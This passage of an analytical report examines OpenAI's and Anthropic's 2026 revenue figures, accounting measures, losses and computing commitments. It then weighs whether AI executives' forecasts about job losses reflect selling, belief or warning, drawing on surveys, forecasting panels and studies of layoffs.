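OpenAI's figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed people familiar with the company's finances in reporting that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion and that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. In early October the Financial Times put the September figure at nearly $50 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*.

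Mills explained the difference on 8 October. The $70 billion came from information shared with investors, who wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's. It therefore included the partners' share of sales. The $50 billion followed OpenAI's usual accounting, which excludes that share. Both figures described the same business in the same month, but readers in September could not have known that one of them used Anthropic's method.

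Adding the partners' share raised OpenAI's figure by 40%, a surprisingly large adjustment given that removing it from Anthropic's would lower that figure by only 6–10%. This could happen if OpenAI's partners keep most of what they collect. In a hypothetical case where they sold $25 billion of OpenAI's services a year and passed on a fifth, OpenAI would report $5 billion from those sales under net reporting and $25 billion under gross reporting. Until the real split is public, the $70 billion figure deserves less trust than the $50 billion one.

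A day after the Financial Times report, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach a run-rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. The September headline had also given a figure of $70 billion, so readers who remembered it could have concluded that OpenAI was planning for no growth.

| Run-rate | When | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| nearly $70 billion | September 2026 | sales including the partners' share |
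| about $50 billion | September 2026 | OpenAI's usual accounting |
| $70 billion | end of December 2026 | what OpenAI expected to reach |
| $50 billion | end of November 2026 | what OpenAI had reached |

OpenAI's recognised revenue supports the lower September figure. *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time between July and September, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter. That is a yearly pace of $40 billion as of mid-August, the middle of the quarter. If revenue kept growing by 50% a quarter, the pace six weeks later would be $40 billion × √1.5, or about $49 billion, close to the figure of about $50 billion that OpenAI gave investors.

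The same figures show that Anthropic was well ahead of OpenAI in that quarter. It reported revenue of $17.0 billion, and subtracting 10% for the resellers' share would still leave $15.3 billion, about 50% more than OpenAI's revenue.

### The missed target

OpenAI's run-rate then barely changed between the end of September and the end of November, when it was $50 billion, the Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December. That was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026).

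A shortfall of nearly 20% means that OpenAI had expected a run-rate of about $62 billion by then. That would have required growth of $6 billion a month, and the same pace would bring the run-rate to about $68 billion at the end of December. This is very close to the $70 billion in the October report, so both numbers probably come from the same plan. To still reach $70 billion, OpenAI would have to increase its run-rate by 40% in a single month.

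*오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that the Journal's sources blamed the shortfall on the weak launch of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, and said that neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as the company hoped. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was at an early stage of realising the technology's economic potential and that its advertising business was growing fast. ChatGPT advertising has reached a run-rate of $3 billion. If that is part of the $50 billion and grew during those two months, revenue from everything else must have been flat or fallen slightly.

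Some headlines got the story wrong. The News International's headline says that OpenAI "unveils" its targets, but the company announced nothing, and the numbers came from people who spoke to a newspaper. Fortune's headline for an article by Forlini (2026) is *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. A stagnant growth rate would mean that revenue was still rising by the same percentage as before, but revenue itself had levelled off, which is much worse for OpenAI.

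OpenAI missed its target of $70 billion by December, but that alone doesn't make the target an overclaim. Its revenue had just grown by nearly half in one quarter, and reaching the target would have required 40% growth in the next, which was ambitious but not absurd. Whether OpenAI had good reasons to expect that growth depends on what it knew about GPT-6.2 in early October, which hasn't been made public.

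Recognised revenue will also look better than the flat run-rate. If OpenAI's pace stays at $50 billion until the end of December, it will book about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. An executive could then truthfully announce record revenue and 25% quarterly growth, even though monthly sales stayed flat throughout the quarter.

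## Are AI labs profitable?

OpenAI has large operating losses and spends far more cash than it takes in. Anthropic is close to breaking even on its day-to-day business, but its accounts for the first half of 2026 include four correct figures that give very different impressions of its profitability: a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, a loss of $693 million for the half, an "adjusted" profit of about $1.6 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion.

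### From a small loss to a huge one

Operating income is what is left of revenue after the costs of running the business, such as computing, salaries and marketing. It leaves out interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its running costs were therefore just under $17 billion. Since the second quarter was profitable, the first must have lost about $1.67 billion:

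−$1.667 billion + $0.974 billion = −$0.693 billion

The rest of the $80.7 billion net loss comes almost entirely from how convertible notes are accounted for, rather than from running the business. Anthropic had raised money through these notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the company's valuation rises, so does the value of the shares the lenders will get, and the accounts treat this increase as an expense. Suppose a startup borrows $10 million through notes that will convert into 1% of the company. If its valuation rises from $1 billion to $5 billion, the notes are worth $50 million and the startup books a $40 million loss, although it hasn't paid out any money.

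The Associated Press put this charge at $94 billion for the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts the third-quarter portion at $21.9 billion, which leaves about $72 billion for the first half. The remaining gap of roughly $8 billion must come from other items outside operating income, such as interest, tax or further financial losses.

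Mowshowitz dismisses the $80 billion as a paper loss, because the notes have in effect already become shares. He is right that the loss didn't reduce Anthropic's cash, but the notes left other shareholders owning less of the company than if the same investors had bought shares at the later, higher price. Some investors have booked gains from the same rise in Anthropic's valuation. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* found in Amazon's accounts.

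### What "adjusted" leaves out

A company calculates adjusted operating income by adding costs of its own choosing back to its operating result. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's at $1.62 billion for the first half, which is $2.3 billion better than its operating loss. Anthropic leaves out the pay it gives employees in shares and the cost of matching their donations to charity, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The revaluation of the notes explains none of the difference, because it was never part of the operating loss.

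Share pay is a cost, although many technology companies leave it out of their adjusted figures and have some reason to, since it uses no cash. An engineer who earns $300,000 in cash and $200,000 in shares appears in those figures as costing $300,000. The other shareholders bear the rest by owning a smaller part of the company. If Anthropic stopped giving its staff shares, it would need to pay them more cash to keep them. Excluding the donation charges is easier to justify, although they will recur for as long as the programme runs.

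| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | about −$0.6 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | about +$2.2 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | +$2.5 billion |

The adjusted second-quarter figure comes from Anthropic's stated margin of 19%. Subtracting that figure from the half-year total gives the adjusted first-quarter figure.

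In the third quarter, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Anthropic attributed its operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of donation-matching charges. Rijo's headline mentions only the computing, but without the donation charges Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of the $5.0 billion probably wasn't an extra cost, because Anthropic would have paid for that computing anyway, at a lower price. If short-term computing costs 50% more than long-term computing (an invented figure), the extra cost was about $1.7 billion.

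Still, the business's adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the high cost of computing. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

Anthropic's cash flow was better than either measure of profit. In the first half, its operations brought in $3.93 billion and it spent $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, Tully reports, leaving about $3.45 billion of free cash flow. Stock-based pay and other costs left out of the adjusted figure explain roughly half the gap between the operating loss and the cash from operations. The rest probably came from items such as interest on savings, customer prepayments and bills not yet due. Prepayments and unpaid bills help most while a company is growing fast, so Anthropic can't count on the same boost if growth slows.

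### OpenAI's leaked accounts

Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, lists the main lines:

| 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | −7.50 |
| Research and development | −19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | −5.73 |
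| General and administrative | −1.57 |
| **Operating loss** | **−20.92** |
| Changes in the value of financial instruments | −41.55 |
| Other items, such as interest | +2.12 |
| **Net loss** | **−60.35** |
| Part of the loss assigned to other owners | +21.82 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **−38.53** |

Most news reports quoted the last figure, which is a poor guide to how the business is doing. It includes a $41.55 billion revaluation, similar to Anthropic's, which Zitron links to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company that year. It also leaves out $21.82 billion of the loss, because accounting rules require a company to assign part of its loss to outsiders who own stakes in parts of the group. Zitron described this as removing costs, but the assignment doesn't reduce the group's total loss.

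The nearly eightfold increase in Zitron's headline is from $5.09 billion in 2024 to $38.53 billion in 2025. OpenAI's operating loss grew only 2.4-fold, from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion, while its revenue grew 3.5-fold. Its operating loss per dollar of revenue therefore fell from $2.37 to $1.60.

That is an improvement, but $20.92 billion is still a huge loss, and none of it is a one-off. OpenAI's revenue exceeded its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running the models for customers, by $5.57 billion. Research spending accounts for most of the loss, but without it OpenAI would still have lost $1.7 billion, and customers would soon have left for labs with newer models.

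OpenAI's loss has kept growing in 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, put it at $10.9 billion for the third quarter, while Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cited a Financial Times figure of about $13.5 billion. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 explains in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) that the lower figure is adjusted to exclude $2.6 billion of share-based pay. On that adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 per dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter.

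Anthropic's and OpenAI's results are comparable only when the same measure is used for both. Before adjustments, Anthropic lost $0.6 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI lost $13.5 billion. After adjustments, Anthropic made $2.5 billion and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion.

OpenAI's cash forecasts have also got worse. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The earlier forecast for 2026 must have been about $25 billion. The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue will triple to about $105 billion, Dina reports. To bring in that much over the year, OpenAI would have to raise its run-rate from $50 billion in November to about $160 billion by the end of 2027, assuming it rises by the same amount each month.

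A July presentation put OpenAI's total cash burn from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion, down from about $305 billion in a May forecast. Its planned spending on computing by 2030 rose from about $600 billion, the target it gave investors in February, to $856 billion in the July presentation. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the $856 billion may cover more kinds of infrastructure, and that burn can fall while spending rises because partners finance much of the building. If the $278 billion total still holds, OpenAI expects to burn an average of $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, more than it forecasts for either 2026 or 2027.

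OpenAI had roughly $25 billion in cash at the start of 2026, so it depends on investors and lenders to fund its spending. In early December it was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round and had given investors more time.

### The profit that made headlines in May

In May 2026 Anthropic told investors that it expected its first quarterly operating profit, of $559 million, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, wrote that this was "defying skeptics of the AI boom". Analytics Drift's newsletter *Today's signal* urged readers to look at the footnotes first. The forecast excluded share-based pay, and Anthropic was getting cheap computing from SpaceX in two of the quarter's three months.

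Fortune (2026) reported that in August Bloomberg saw documents in which Anthropic told prospective investors that its "adjusted operating income" for the quarter had been positive. The public had no definition of "adjusted" until the S-1 came out in late October, so people argued about the profit for five months without knowing exactly which costs it included. The sceptics were right to complain about this. Leaked margins remained unreliable even in October, when Bloomberg reported an adjusted margin of 11% for the third quarter and the amended filing gave 15% about a week later.

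However, the filing showed that Anthropic's second-quarter profit didn't depend on leaving out share pay. The company made $974 million after counting share pay as an expense, well above its forecast, which had excluded it. With share pay excluded, the profit was about four times the forecast.

The objection about SpaceX is harder to dismiss. The full price was $1.25 billion a month, or $2.5 billion for May and June, so a 39% discount would have equalled the whole quarter's profit. According to the newsletter Augment Pulse, Zitron had also argued before the filing that the forecast reflected favourable accounting for computing costs. But Anthropic was still moving onto SpaceX's machines in those months, so it may have paid less partly because it was getting less computing capacity. Accountants also often spread an introductory discount over the life of a contract, in which case the discount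 would have had little effect on one quarter's profit.

The evidence so far supports Analytics Drift's warning against calling the profit a turning point. The second quarter was the only profitable one of Anthropic's last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The quarterly figures are also unaudited.

The best evidence for Anthropic is the rise in its revenue per dollar spent on computing. Tully reports that each dollar spent on computing infrastructure brought in less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025, but $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This contradicts the idea that a lab must lose more money as it sells more. At the old ratio, the second quarter's sales would have required about $16.5 billion of computing, but Anthropic spent $5.6 billion. The ratio probably slipped in the third quarter because of the expensive short-term rentals.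 It was still far better than a year earlier, because revenue had grown about twelvefold while spending on computing had grown not quite fivefold.

### Why the commitments have so many totals

Since the filing, Zitron has mainly argued that Anthropic's past results are a poor guide to its future. *Exit Liquidity* (Zitron, 2026) calls the S-1 "the best Anthropic will ever look", because the company now has more than $430 billion of obligations that it can't cancel. Zitron also accuses Anthropic of deliberately misleading investors on a scale unprecedented for a share sale. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, which discloses those obligations, but their size is a serious concern.

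Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $145 billion to more than $1 trillion. Before the S-1, outsiders could only add up announced deals. InterCapital counted at least $145 billion in deals with Amazon and SpaceX but had no figure for Google. The first version of the S-1 gave amounts for individual contracts but left the overall total blank. Tully counted $630 billion in seven infrastructure contracts, 70% of which Anthropic couldn't cancel, while Mowshowitz counted about $800 billion. The amended filing of 2 November gave a total, which includes contracts Anthropic signed after September and leases that haven't started yet.

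| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| at least $145 billion | announced deals with Amazon and SpaceX |
| $441 billion | the part of seven infrastructure contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
| $447.5 billion | all commitments due by the end of 2030 |
| $630 billion | the seven infrastructure contracts in full |
| $895.4 billion | all purchase commitments and leases, nearly all due by 2045 |
| $1.05–1.07 trillion | the same, plus estimated payments under contracts with no fixed dollar amount |

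The $441 billion figure excludes contracts that Anthropic can cancel, while the $447.5 billion figure excludes payments due after 2030. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is for arrangements that Anthropic or a supplier may be able to end, or that will start only if certain conditions are met. That leaves about $682 billion in firm commitments.

The totals also keep growing. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

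### Can Anthropic afford them?

The payments due soonest are the most useful for judging this. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Another $378 billion falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. To keep computing's share of revenue from rising above its second-quarter level, Anthropic will need sales of around $240 billion a year, three and a half times the current pace. This estimate is rough because some of the money will buy equipment that lasts for years, and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts.

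Growth of that size over several years is plausible for a company whose revenue has just grown twelvefold in one year. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, had estimated that Anthropic's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent over $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. MarketWatch noted that the $447.5 billion due by then was less than some analysts had feared.

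Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), or more than $100 billion, according to Dina. Even with the lower figure, the total is about $228 billion. If sales cover Anthropic's other costs, that money alone could meet all its commitments until about the start of 2029. These reserves make a sudden collapse unlikely, but they can't pay for two decades of contracts.

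Investors seem fairly confident in Anthropic, but less so than on its first day of trading, when the shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By early December, the company was worth $1.4 trillion, slightly less than its $1.5 trillion valuation at listing.

Anthropic's strategy has changed a lot in a year. In December 2025, Dario Amodei said that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", because revenue adds to profit while a data centre reduces it. According to Fortune (2026), he also thought Anthropic would probably overtake OpenAI's revenue within a year, and it did. But the company is now buying chips and equipping its own data centres, which Tully calls "totally new" for a business that used to spend so little on equipment. The economist Paul Kedrosky, whom Zitron quotes, expects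 this to make Anthropic's finances look worse.

### Suppliers who are also investors

Critics of the AI boom often say that the same money is circulating among the same companies. According to its accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its main investors, $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue. Anthropic has similar ties to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are its investors, suppliers and resellers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of its shares as "primarily strategic business partners". Those shares carry almost no voting rights, so the partners' power over Anthropic comes mainly from their contracts.

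Suppose a cloud provider invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all renting the provider's computers. The provider reports $10 billion of extra revenue. The lab reports $10 billion of extra costs and no extra revenue, because an investment isn't a sale. This circular arrangement makes the provider's business look better, but the lab's accounts look worse until it sells something to other people.

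An investor can improve a lab's results only by buying its products or by charging it less than the market price. OpenAI received $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft in 2025, so these two investors provided at most 9% of its revenue. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes through its investors' cloud marketplaces, but the companies that use Claude ultimately pay for it. The filing therefore offers little evidence that investors' money is creating Anthropic's sales. It is still unclear whether Anthropic's suppliers charge it a fair price, because the contracts aren't public.

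A bigger danger is that a fall in demand for AI could hurt Anthropic and its cloud providers at the same time. Anthropic's sales would drop, and the providers would lose revenue from one of their largest customers. Their stakes in Anthropic would also lose value just as it needed more money from them.

Demand for AI depends on whether the companies that pay for it benefit. Zitron quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who says AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry. Anthropic's accounts show how much customers spend, but not whether they benefit. Many customers can stop paying almost immediately if they decide AI isn't worth the money, but some of Anthropic's long-term contracts require it to pay for computing capacity it doesn't use.

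## Why do executives make these claims, and who acts on them?

Executives have commercial reasons to make bold claims about AI, but some also seem to believe their forecasts and have run their companies accordingly. Other managers act on similar expectations. In a survey of about 1,000 executives, more than 600 said their companies had cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do later. It is harder to tell how much executives' claims influence students, workers and investors, who can also see for themselves that the technology is improving.

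### Selling, believing or warning

An executive who forecasts that AI will replace office workers may be trying to attract investors, customers or recruits. They may also sincerely expect it to happen, or want to give people time to prepare. These motives often go together, since an executive can profit from a forecast and still believe it.

Readers can't infer an executive's motive from public statements, because an executive could make the same forecast to sell a product, out of sincere belief or out of concern for society. However, executives with different motives should behave differently.

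| Motive | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Selling | The message changes with the audience, or gets bolder when the company needs money or staff |
| Belief | Private plans match the public forecasts, and the company stakes its own money on them |
| Warning | The speaker proposes remedies that would cost the company something, and keeps warning when it is bad for business |

Meta's internal plans are rare evidence that an executive believed his own forecast. A year after Zuckerberg predicted an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer, he was privately considering shrinking many teams by up to 60%. If he had only wanted to impress investors, he would have had little reason to plan around the same idea internally. A wish to cut costs could have led to similar plans, but he probably believed the forecast and got the timing wrong, as he more or less told his staff in the summer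 of 2026.

### How a warning can sell

Executives are very positive about AI when they talk to investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* analysed what managers said about productivity on earnings calls from 2000 to 2025. Managers described productivity as rising in 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI, compared with about 75% of those that didn't. Hardly anyone said AI had lowered productivity.

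This looks like selling, but it could also be honest optimism, because most of the AI sentences were about the future, and projects that haven't started have had no chance to fail.

A forecast of mass job losses can appeal to investors because it implies a huge market for AI. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If each costs an employer $100,000 a year (an invented figure), AI that did a tenth of the work would replace about $320 billion of labour a year. If AI labs charged a third of that amount, they would bring in over $100 billion a year, well above Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

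The timing of Anthropic's warning about mass unemployment is weak evidence of a sales campaign. About two months before it sold shares to the public, the company said that AI could lead to both rapid growth and mass unemployment by 2030, according to Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). But Amodei had forecast unemployment of 10–20% more than a year earlier.

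The desire to sell also can't explain why people who sell AI disagree about jobs. Jensen Huang's company depends on demand for AI at least as much as Amodei's does, yet Huang rejects the warnings. And frightening people is risky for AI companies, because a public that expects to lose its jobs may demand stricter regulation or refuse to work for them.

Anthropic's motives are under more suspicion now that it has shareholders to please. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, which is now a $1 trillion public company in a bitter split with the safety movement that helped create it.

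### What Anthropic's staff expect

If Anthropic's leaders were exaggerating for effect, their employees should be less impressed. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic employees and American adults similar questions. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part. The last two rows of this table also come from Zhou's summary.

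| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to take over | 75% | 28% |
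| Economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The growth rates come from putting each group's answers into an economic model. An economy growing at 17.1% a year doubles in about four and a half years. Even the American public's answers imply 5.4% growth, well above what rich countries are used to.

These answers suggest that Anthropic's executives are saying what people inside the company believe. Among both staff and the public, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff therefore differ from the public mainly in how capable they think AI will become. Anyone who shared their view of its capabilities would probably worry about jobs too, even if they owned no shares.

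The survey was still likely to favor the company's claims, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and employees gain financially if investors come to agree with them. Anthropic also ran the survey itself and published it ten days before making its S-1 public. The respondents were employees in general, so their answers can't show what Amodei thinks.

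Anthropic's hiring is better evidence than its opinions, because the company bears the consequences of hiring the wrong people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. Zhou reports that the share fell from 27% to 9%, and that about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. If Anthropic is wrong about what Claude can do, hiring fewer junior people will leave it with too few experienced engineers in a few years. However, a famous company that can pay very high salaries might have hired mostly senior people anyway.

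None of this makes the forecasts accurate. Geoffrey Hinton was presumably sincere when he advised people to stop training radiologists, but his advice was bad. The developers in METR's 2025 trial sincerely believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, only 3% gave answers odd enough to exclude, but METR still suspected that many overestimated how much value AI added. The 59% of Anthropic's staff who say AI makes a task at least four times faster are making the same kind of estimate.

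### What outside forecasters expect

People who don't work at an AI lab tend to expect slower change. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In spring 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system had met two conditions. The system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

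According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming by 2039, and the median superforecaster's date was 2047. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a rough chance of 20% by 2039:

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

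That differs greatly from Suleyman's forecast that AI would fully automate most professional computer tasks by August 2027. But it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's staff, because an AI system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be worse than a good divorce lawyer at handling clients. The panel's conditions cover every office occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years.

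The panel may also be too cautious. It forecast how long a software task AI could complete with an 80% success rate, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half more doublings, so the median expert's forecast of eight hours by 2030 already looks late. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028.

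The outsiders' job forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate just because they are more moderate. Amodei's and Zuckerberg's predictions about programming have been too early, but this panel has also been wrong, expecting models to improve on tests more slowly than they did. The panel's distant dates for jobs may partly reflect that mastering every occupation is much harder than passing a software test.

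### Amodei's defence and Huang's answer

In the May 2025 Axios interview where he gave his unemployment forecast, Amodei said he warns about job losses because the makers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He expected critics to accuse him of hype, and asked them to consider what would happen if he turned out to be right.

He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn from their models, which governments could redistribute, and admitted that this wasn't in his economic interest. On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, a 3% tax would have come to about $510 million. His support for such a tax is some evidence that the warning is sincere, but not strong evidence, because the tax may never become law and Anthropic would pay nothing unless it did.

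A change to Anthropic's products that reduced its sales would be stronger evidence. In September 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said at a Harvard forum that his team was exploring whether the company could steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) describes this work as part of a wider effort to weigh the public harms of the company's decisions against its commercial interests.

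Huang responded to Amodei at a technology conference in Paris in June 2025 and said, "I pretty much disagree with almost everything he says." Huang said Amodei considered AI so dangerous and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang also argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive.

Huang has a point that a frightening account of AI could help an established lab if it led governments to restrict competitors. But he sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, so those restrictions would hurt his business. He is also vague about the jobs he expects. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, complained in the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions* that Huang tells people who ask what new jobs AI will create to use their imagination. Huang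 and the established labs both have something to gain, but we can't use their motives to predict how many jobs there will be in 2030.

### When a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists have argued since the 1990s that a forecast about technology can help bring about what it describes. Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher, set out the idea in his 1993 dissertation, *Promising Technology*. If enough people find a promise about what a technology will do credible, the promise attracts money and staff. Those who have committed themselves then expect results, so the promise becomes a requirement, and the engineers have to meet it or explain why they can't. Competitors join in because they would fall behind if the promise came true without them.

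Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente brought this research together in a 2006 article, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. They called expectations "performative", meaning that stating an expectation has effects as well as describing a possible future. Expectations help people decide what to work on and whom to work with, and make it easier to justify spending.

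Moore's law is a common example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers then planned their products around that pace, because each expected the others to keep up.

AI labs are in a similar position. Anthropic ordered large amounts of computing power because it expected to grow, and it now needs that growth to pay the $69.8 billion it owes in the year to September 2027. Its engineers and sales staff are under pressure to make Amodei's forecasts come true, or at least the profitable parts.

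Some evidence from other companies fits the idea that optimism attracts money. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) used earnings calls to identify American listed companies that were positive about AI. Growth in spending on equipment and research came entirely from the largest of these companies. This correlation doesn't show that optimism caused the spending, because a company that has already decided to build data centres will naturally speak well of AI, and the biggest spenders include the companies that sell it.

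We also can't use the theory to predict which promises will come true. Musk's promises of self-driving cars helped him attract money and talented engineers, but the cars missed his deadlines by years. Borup and colleagues acknowledged that disappointment often follows high hopes. They also noted that people close to the research tend to be more aware of its uncertainties than people further away. Anthropic's staff don't fit that pattern, because they are much closer to AI than the public and much more confident about it.

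Critics can spread the same promises. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He argued that many critics accept a company's account of how powerful its product is and merely predict terrible results instead of wonderful ones. A campaigner who warns that AI is about to destroy half of all entry-level office jobs is repeating Amodei's forecast and giving investors a reason to think that Anthropic's product works. Readers who hear the claim from both a seller and a critic may take this for independent confirmation, although neither has checked it.

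Vinsel's argument is a good reason to ask where a critic got the numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong. If AI can soon do most office work, warning people about it is useful, even if the warnings also help Anthropic sell its products.

### Managers who cut first

The clearest effect of these expectations is on jobs. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,006 executives worldwide, conducted for Harvard Business Review in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 600 said their organisations had already reduced staff in anticipation of AI. Cheapism reported that only 2%, or about 20 organisations, had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

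The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 2% covers only large cuts and the 600 include small ones, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of these employers were acting on a forecast. Some may have said "anticipation" when the real reason was weak sales. The survey can't show what persuaded them. An executive might expect AI to take over invoicing because Sam Altman said it would, or because a trial in the accounts department went well.

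A company that lays people off before AI can do their work is betting on when the technology will be ready, as well as on whether it will work. Suppose a company with 100 employees expects AI to take over a fifth of their work within a year, and lays off 20 of them now. Until the AI is ready, the remaining 80 have to do 25% more work each or leave some of it undone. If the AI is two years late, the company may lose more through mistakes and resignations than it saved in pay.

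So far the cuts don't seem to have brought higher returns. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion (Angelo, 2026). About 80% reported reducing their workforce, but the companies that made cuts were no more likely to report high returns than those that didn't. The returns may come later, or companies in trouble may have been quicker to cut.

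*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found little sign that AI would reduce total employment soon. Executives at larger companies expected AI to shrink their workforces, while those at smaller companies expected modest growth. This might be because investors put more pressure on the heads of large companies to have an AI plan. Large companies also employ more people in routine clerical work, which the survey found was declining, so the difference may reflect what AI can do in each kind of company.

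### Students

Students choose a degree years before they look for a job, so they depend on forecasts even more than employers do. In an autumn 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, most responding departments had fewer computing undergraduates than a year earlier.

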